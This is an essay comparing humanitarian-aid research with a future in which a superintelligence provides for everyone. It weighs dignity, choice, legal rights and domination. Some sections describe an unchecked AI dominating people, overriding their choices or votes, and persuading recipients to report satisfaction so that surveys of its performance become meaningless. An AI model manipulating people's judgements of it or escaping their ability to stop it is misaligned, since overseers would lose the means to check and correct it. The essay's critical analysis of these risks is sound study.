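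An experiment reported in *Social Observability and Demand for Transfers* suggests that people dislike being seen applying for aid. Low-income participants earned money from laboratory tasks and could then apply for a payment from a fund reserved for the lowest earners. Making the application public cut the share who applied by 31 percentage points. The share fell by another 10 points when the money came partly from other participants. Universal, private provision by a superintelligence would avoid both problems, because receiving aid would reveal nothing about a person and no peer would be paying for it. The shame could return if some people needed extra help and others could see them getting it.

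The remaining causes are harder, partly because the research on human aid seldom shows which of two reasons people had for a complaint.

### Wanting someone to visit

Syrians in Lebanon disliked getting decisions by text message, partly because they thought UNHCR could not understand their situation without seeing it. If that was their only objection, a superintelligence with accurate information could resolve it and still send decisions by text.

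But people also value the visit itself. Mosel and Holloway quote Red Cross standards that connect dignity with "taking the time and having the empathy to listen". Taking the time means something because an aid worker has limited time and could have spent it with someone else. A superintelligence that can talk to a billion people at once doesn't have to turn anyone else away to talk to one of them.

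People may not need that sacrifice to feel understood. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to persuade members of the public in short text conversations. In a fundraising experiment, participants found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than professional canvassers. In another experiment, the researchers made an AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. Participants then rated it 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale, but felt 6.8 points less understood.

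These were survey participants who chatted for about 15 minutes and did not depend on the other party for shelter. An agency could get closer to an answer by taking families whose aid it has already approved, correctly and in full, and randomly assigning half to be told by text and half in person. Since the decision would be the same for both groups, its accuracy could not explain any difference in how respected they felt.

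Until a superintelligence provides aid, the best guide is what recipients have said about existing aid. The Syrians tied their complaint to what UNHCR could know, which suggests that the problem was ignorance. Rohingya refugees said they felt dignified when aid workers stopped by to ask how they were. Nothing depended on those conversations, so the attention itself must have mattered. That attention may not have to come from the provider. If machines did most of the work, relatives and neighbours would have far more time to visit one another. A human visitor sent by the provider would be less convincing if she had no more influence over the decision than an aid worker who can't change the formula's result.

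### Choosing when the provider knows better

Cash recipients in Shapiro's trial in Kenya had a higher opinion of the organisation than people who got chicks or fertiliser, though they ended up no better off. If choice is useful only because people know their own needs best, it would stop being useful once a provider knew those needs better.

Suppose the provider can predict with near certainty that a woman would pick chicks over seed. It could send her the chicks she wants without asking. If she would still rather have been asked, she values something besides getting the chicks.

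In Kenya, giving people cash may have conveyed trust, since recipients were slightly more inclined to say that NGOs trust the people they help. But a superintelligence that lets a recipient choose can't be telling her that her judgement is as good as its own, because they both know it isn't. It could only be accepting that the decision is hers, even if she gets it wrong. People already treat each other this way. For example, a surgeon won't operate without a patient's consent, even when sure that the patient is wrong to refuse.

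Better knowledge also can't settle every question. Rohingya women disagreed about whether to break purdah in order to work. A superintelligence could tell each of them what she would earn and how her neighbours would react, but she would still have to decide which mattered more to her. (If there are facts about what people ought to value, it might discover those too. Philosophers have not agreed that there are.)

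Abundance makes it harder to justify overruling people's choices. A refugee family that trades its food for the wrong medicine goes hungry for the rest of the month. If the provider can replace the food the next morning, the mistake does very little harm and the family may learn from it. The case for overruling people is strongest when they can't undo a choice, or when it harms someone else, as when a parent refuses treatment for a sick child.

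Choice would therefore probably keep much of its value, but the Kenyan trial is only modest evidence for this. Cash increased people's feelings of autonomy and respect only slightly, and nobody in the trial chose between the options.

### A right or a kindness

Americans in an experiment by Kassirer and colleagues imagined less shame about taking money from the government than from a charity, and unemployed South Africans did not feel indebted for their state grants. These findings seem to favour making provision a legal right over relying on a superintelligence's kindness.

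This finding carries over less clearly than it appears to, because the ease may come from having paid taxes. A child born after machines had taken over production would never pay tax on a wage. She might still claim a share as an heir, since generations of human work would have gone into the machines. That is close to the "rightful share" that residents of Alexandra demanded from the shops, and they had not earned it in any ordinary sense either.

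Distance may also have spared the South Africans embarrassment, and an unchecked superintelligence would be at least as remote as their grant office. So people might feel no shame about taking its food, even if they had no legal right to it.

A legal right to aid is valuable because it gives people recourse when something goes wrong. With such a right, the man in Tripoli who felt like a beggar could have demanded a reason and appealed. An unchecked provider could publish a list of entitlements and honour them all for a century, but if it stopped, people would have nobody to appeal to.

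### The pets of kind owners

In 1970, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said of future machines, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Some people like the idea, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who has said we want to be the family pet. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that being kept as pets would be slavery, however well the machines treated us.

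Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, relies on Philip Pettit's view that being free means that nobody dominates you. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, meaning that nothing forces it to respect the other's interests or opinions. This is domination even if the party never interferes, just as a dog allowed to roam the house is still at its owner's mercy.

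*Digital Domination* (2025) applies Pettit's idea of domination to AI. It quotes an earlier version of his definition, the capacity to interfere "with impunity and at will". The camp volunteer who could take a Rohingya family's lentils without punishment had this power, even on days when he took nothing.

Sparrow considers whether a friendly superintelligence could escape the charge. Interfering only for our good would not be enough, because a benevolent dictator might do the same. He grants that it would help if the superintelligence asked us what we want and carried that out, but says a legitimate government must be "hostage to reason" in both senses of the phrase. It must give reasons that citizens accept, and citizens must be able to stop it if they are not convinced, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligence could presumably defeat any such attempt.

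The makers of a superintelligence might instead guarantee that it never wants to harm us. Sparrow replies that we would still be at its mercy as long as it *could* harm us if it wanted to. Only a design that made such a wish impossible would leave us free, and he doubts that anyone could build one. Fixing its motives permanently would also be risky, because its idea of our interests might be wrong or become outdated.

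Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test, which says that free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People who live at the discretion of a superintelligence would have good reason to flatter it, much as pets try to please the person who feeds them. Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, we should reconsider whether to research AI at all.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument would also count against God, because God could interfere in anyone's life and nobody could overthrow him. Someone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should therefore hope that God does not exist, which many people would find strange. Luck suggests that we should want as much freedom as we can have while something can still overrule us for the right reasons.

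To show why, Luck imagines a humanity corrupted by technology that tries to destroy alien civilisations to protect its own luxury. The aliens die in the version where the AI can't act against human interests, but in the other version the AI intervenes. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though the AI dominates us in it. He also gives the example of parents, who dominate their children and arguably should do so.

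The aliens are a good reason to want something that can stop an attack, but not much of a reason to give it control over people who only want somewhere to live. States already claim the legal power to stop violence, and citizens can contest how officials use it. The comparison with parents, which Luck offers with reservations, conflicts with what recipients have said. Displaced Colombians specifically asked aid workers to treat them as adults.

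God is also a convenient comparison because Luck borrows a definition of God as perfectly good. People would have to check whether a superintelligence was good, and it would be cleverer than any of them. Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler. He argues only that it would not be a bad ruler just because people lost some freedom under it.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) leaves open whether human control is worth having beyond the protection it gives our welfare. It presents Pettit's answer, that escaping interference because the powerful happen to like you is different from being safe from it. It also points out that people who can veto an AI at any time for any reason have arbitrary power over it. If the AI turns out to be the kind of being that deserves freedom, Sparrow's argument would also count against the people.

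Rost finds the idea of a trustee more promising. A trustee may act for people who did not choose him and who know less than he does, provided they can end the arrangement. But they must be able to tell when he has failed them, which brings back the problem of understanding what he does.

Aid recipients give some support to Sparrow, who says the benefits of a superintelligence would have to be spectacular to justify giving up freedom. The Rohingya man who compared the camp to a prison had more food than before but minded the confinement, and a woman in Somalia thought recipients should be able to vote on aid. A Syrian woman in Bar Elias, Lebanon, told Mosel and Holloway's colleagues that she would "trade all of the luxuries of life" for respect. But she was speaking of respect in general, which someone could perhaps have without being free in Pettit's sense.

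Some Rohingya, however, named no undignified moment in Bangladesh, even though agencies and soldiers decided nearly everything about their lives. Sparrow could answer that he is describing freedom rather than feelings, and that people can be contented and still be in the position of pets. That answer is consistent, but it means no survey of happy recipients could prove him wrong, and it gives people who care mainly about how recipients feel no reason to agree with him.

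### What satisfaction would be worth

Surveys would show excellent results if people flattered their provider. Some recipients already keep quiet about abuses for fear of losing their aid, and they would have much more to lose if one provider supplied everything. The provider might also be able to talk people into being satisfied.

Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about British policy. They then discussed it by text with a person or an AI, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again.

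| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win £1,000. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments reliably matched the AI's average.

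The AI's main advantage seems to have been quantity. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their minds, whether or not the claims were true. How strongly people felt that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were wrong.

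Persuasion changed what people did as well as what they said. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a system that brings people their food and answers their questions could talk to them every day, including the day of the survey, so its effect might not have time to fade before they respond.

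A shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale converts roughly to half a point on the five-point scale of the aid surveys, enough to raise a respect score of 3.3 to the 3.8 that aid workers got in 2018. People are probably harder to persuade about their own lives than about government policy, since they know, for example, whether their food ran out. In a world of plenty, though, food would not run out, and the remaining complaints would be about whether the provider had divided things fairly, given its real reasons or hidden a better option. Recipients could not easily check any of these themselves.

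Displaced Colombians accepted that others had priority once somebody had explained the rule. This finding is less encouraging if the provider can produce a convincing explanation for any decision, because people's acceptance is then weak evidence that the rule is fair, or even that the provider follows it.

Experiments on existing systems may overstate or understate how persuasive a superintelligence would be. They used text between strangers, and the participants had volunteered. A provider would know every recipient well, but it is unclear how much that would help it persuade them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that one study found messages tailored to a person's psychology significantly more persuasive, while a larger set of experiments found only small gains. A superintelligence might also be able to persuade people in 50 words, so limiting its replies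 to human length might not sufficiently limit its influence.

If the provider were bound by law, people could protect the survey by having independent human interviewers ask the questions and by forbidding the provider to discuss its performance with a randomly chosen group beforehand. If that group were much less satisfied than everyone else, the difference would show how much the provider's talk had raised the other scores. Some of the talk might be useful information, so people would need to check its content too. Nobody could make an unchecked provider follow these rules, even if it agreed to them.

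If people said they were satisfied, that would then be weak evidence of good treatment, because they would say so whether the provider had treated them well or only persuaded them that it had. Dissatisfaction would be more informative. If many people still complained to a provider that had every means of winning them over, something would probably be wrong, or the provider would at least have chosen not to talk them out of complaining.

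### When nobody needs people's work

Good laws and honest surveys would not restore people's experience of providing for themselves. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) assumes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth it creates. Human labour then becomes obsolete. He calls the result "post-instrumentality", a condition in which nobody needs human effort for practical purposes.

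This goes further than the end of poverty. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Book Review* describes most earlier utopias as "shallow" because scarcity and illness remained, though society handled them better. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton's *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) distinguishes a society without work or scarcity from a post-instrumental one. A Rohingya father in a shallow utopia would have the right to work and enough to eat. In Bostrom's utopia, he could still plant rice, but his family would eat just as well if he didn't.

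Many Rohingya felt both most and least dignified when strangers fed them at the border. The kindness would carry over easily to provision by a superintelligence, but the shame might not, depending on why accepting the meal hurt. If it hurt because other men could still feed their families, the shame should fade once nobody has to. But if a father's idea of himself depends on his family needing him, the shame would last, and people who had never been refugees would start to feel it too.

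The interviews contain both ideas. Syrians compared their situation with the professions they had lost and with the rights of Lebanese people around them. A Rohingya man called earning one's livelihood part of Rohingya identity, which doesn't obviously depend on what anyone else is doing. Young South Sudanese refugees told researchers that the lack of education in the camps left them without prospects, and that this hurt their dignity. A superintelligence could teach them well, but there might be no jobs where they could use what they had learned.

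Bostrom also considers a world in which technology can reshape human nature. The provider could then change people so that dependence no longer bothered them, which would remove the complaint in much the same way as persuasion would. The Rohingya father would feel better, but he would no longer care about what he had asked for.

Ideas of dignity change without anyone engineering them, as ideas about fetching water did near Jalalabad. Future generations may find it just as odd that people tied their worth to a wage. If someone set out to change such ideas deliberately, it would matter who was doing it and whether people could refuse.

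People could also decide to keep some work for themselves. If a town voted to stop the provider from supplying bread, it would need its bakers again. The need would be somewhat artificial, since everyone would know the town could reverse the vote, but people would still go without bread if the bakers stopped working. An unchecked provider could ignore the vote, unlike one bound by law.

Sparrow's and Bostrom's worries are therefore largely separate. Effective laws could prevent domination and still leave people with nothing useful to do, and an unchecked provider could dominate people even if it left them plenty of work.

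### Everyone a recipient, with nowhere else to go

Aid today usually passes from people who have more to people who have less. If a superintelligence provided for everybody, there might be no richer human givers. Without them, Colombians would have no foreign staff in expensive cars to resent, and charities would not need pictures of crying mothers to raise money. A superintelligence would also not need recipients to put up with rudeness in return for aid, which might free them of a burden they seldom mention. A man who had lived in Kutupalong camp for ten years told researchers that the Rohingya would be kind even to people who weren't kind to them, "because we understand that they are giving us aid".

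This depends on who owns the superintelligence. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies supplying persuasive AI could gain power even if everyone had equal access to it, because the companies decide which positions it will argue for. The owners of a system that fed everyone would have much more power. If only a few people controlled it, everyone else would again depend on richer human givers, with a larger gap between them than between any refugee and aid worker.

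People would also judge the provider against what they had before. A family rescued from hunger might react as many Rohingya did in 2018, with relief and generous praise. An engineer whose job had disappeared might feel more like the Syrian professionals in Lebanon, who received help but had lost work they were proud of. Their grandchildren would remember neither the hunger nor the lost job, and nothing in the research on displaced people shows how people feel when they have always been provided for.

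Other differences make today's aid look easier to bear, because recipients can sometimes reject a provider or leave. The villagers in the Central African Republic who got latrines instead of classrooms could chase the NGO away. Some refugees move to another country, and many hope to go home. People who disliked a provider that covered the whole world would have nowhere else to go. Even today, having a home to return to is not always enough. Many Rohingya did not want to go back to Myanmar, partly because they expected a Muslim burial in Bangladesh and thought Myanmar would deny them one. They needed a place where they could live and die as they wanted, and a single provider with one set of rules might leave no such place.

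Many recipients today don't know when their aid will stop. A superintelligence that could credibly promise to keep providing would remove that uncertainty and let people plan years ahead. But if the provision never ended, people couldn't think of their dependence as temporary, the way a refugee can expect it to end with the war.

A law could preserve some way for people to leave a provider. People might keep several independent providers so that a family treated badly by one could turn to another, although this would help little if the providers cooperated against them. A country could also set aside land and tools for anyone who would rather live without the provider. Most people would probably never use them, but South Sudanese refugees in Uganda, who already received food aid, still wanted farmland to grow their own food.
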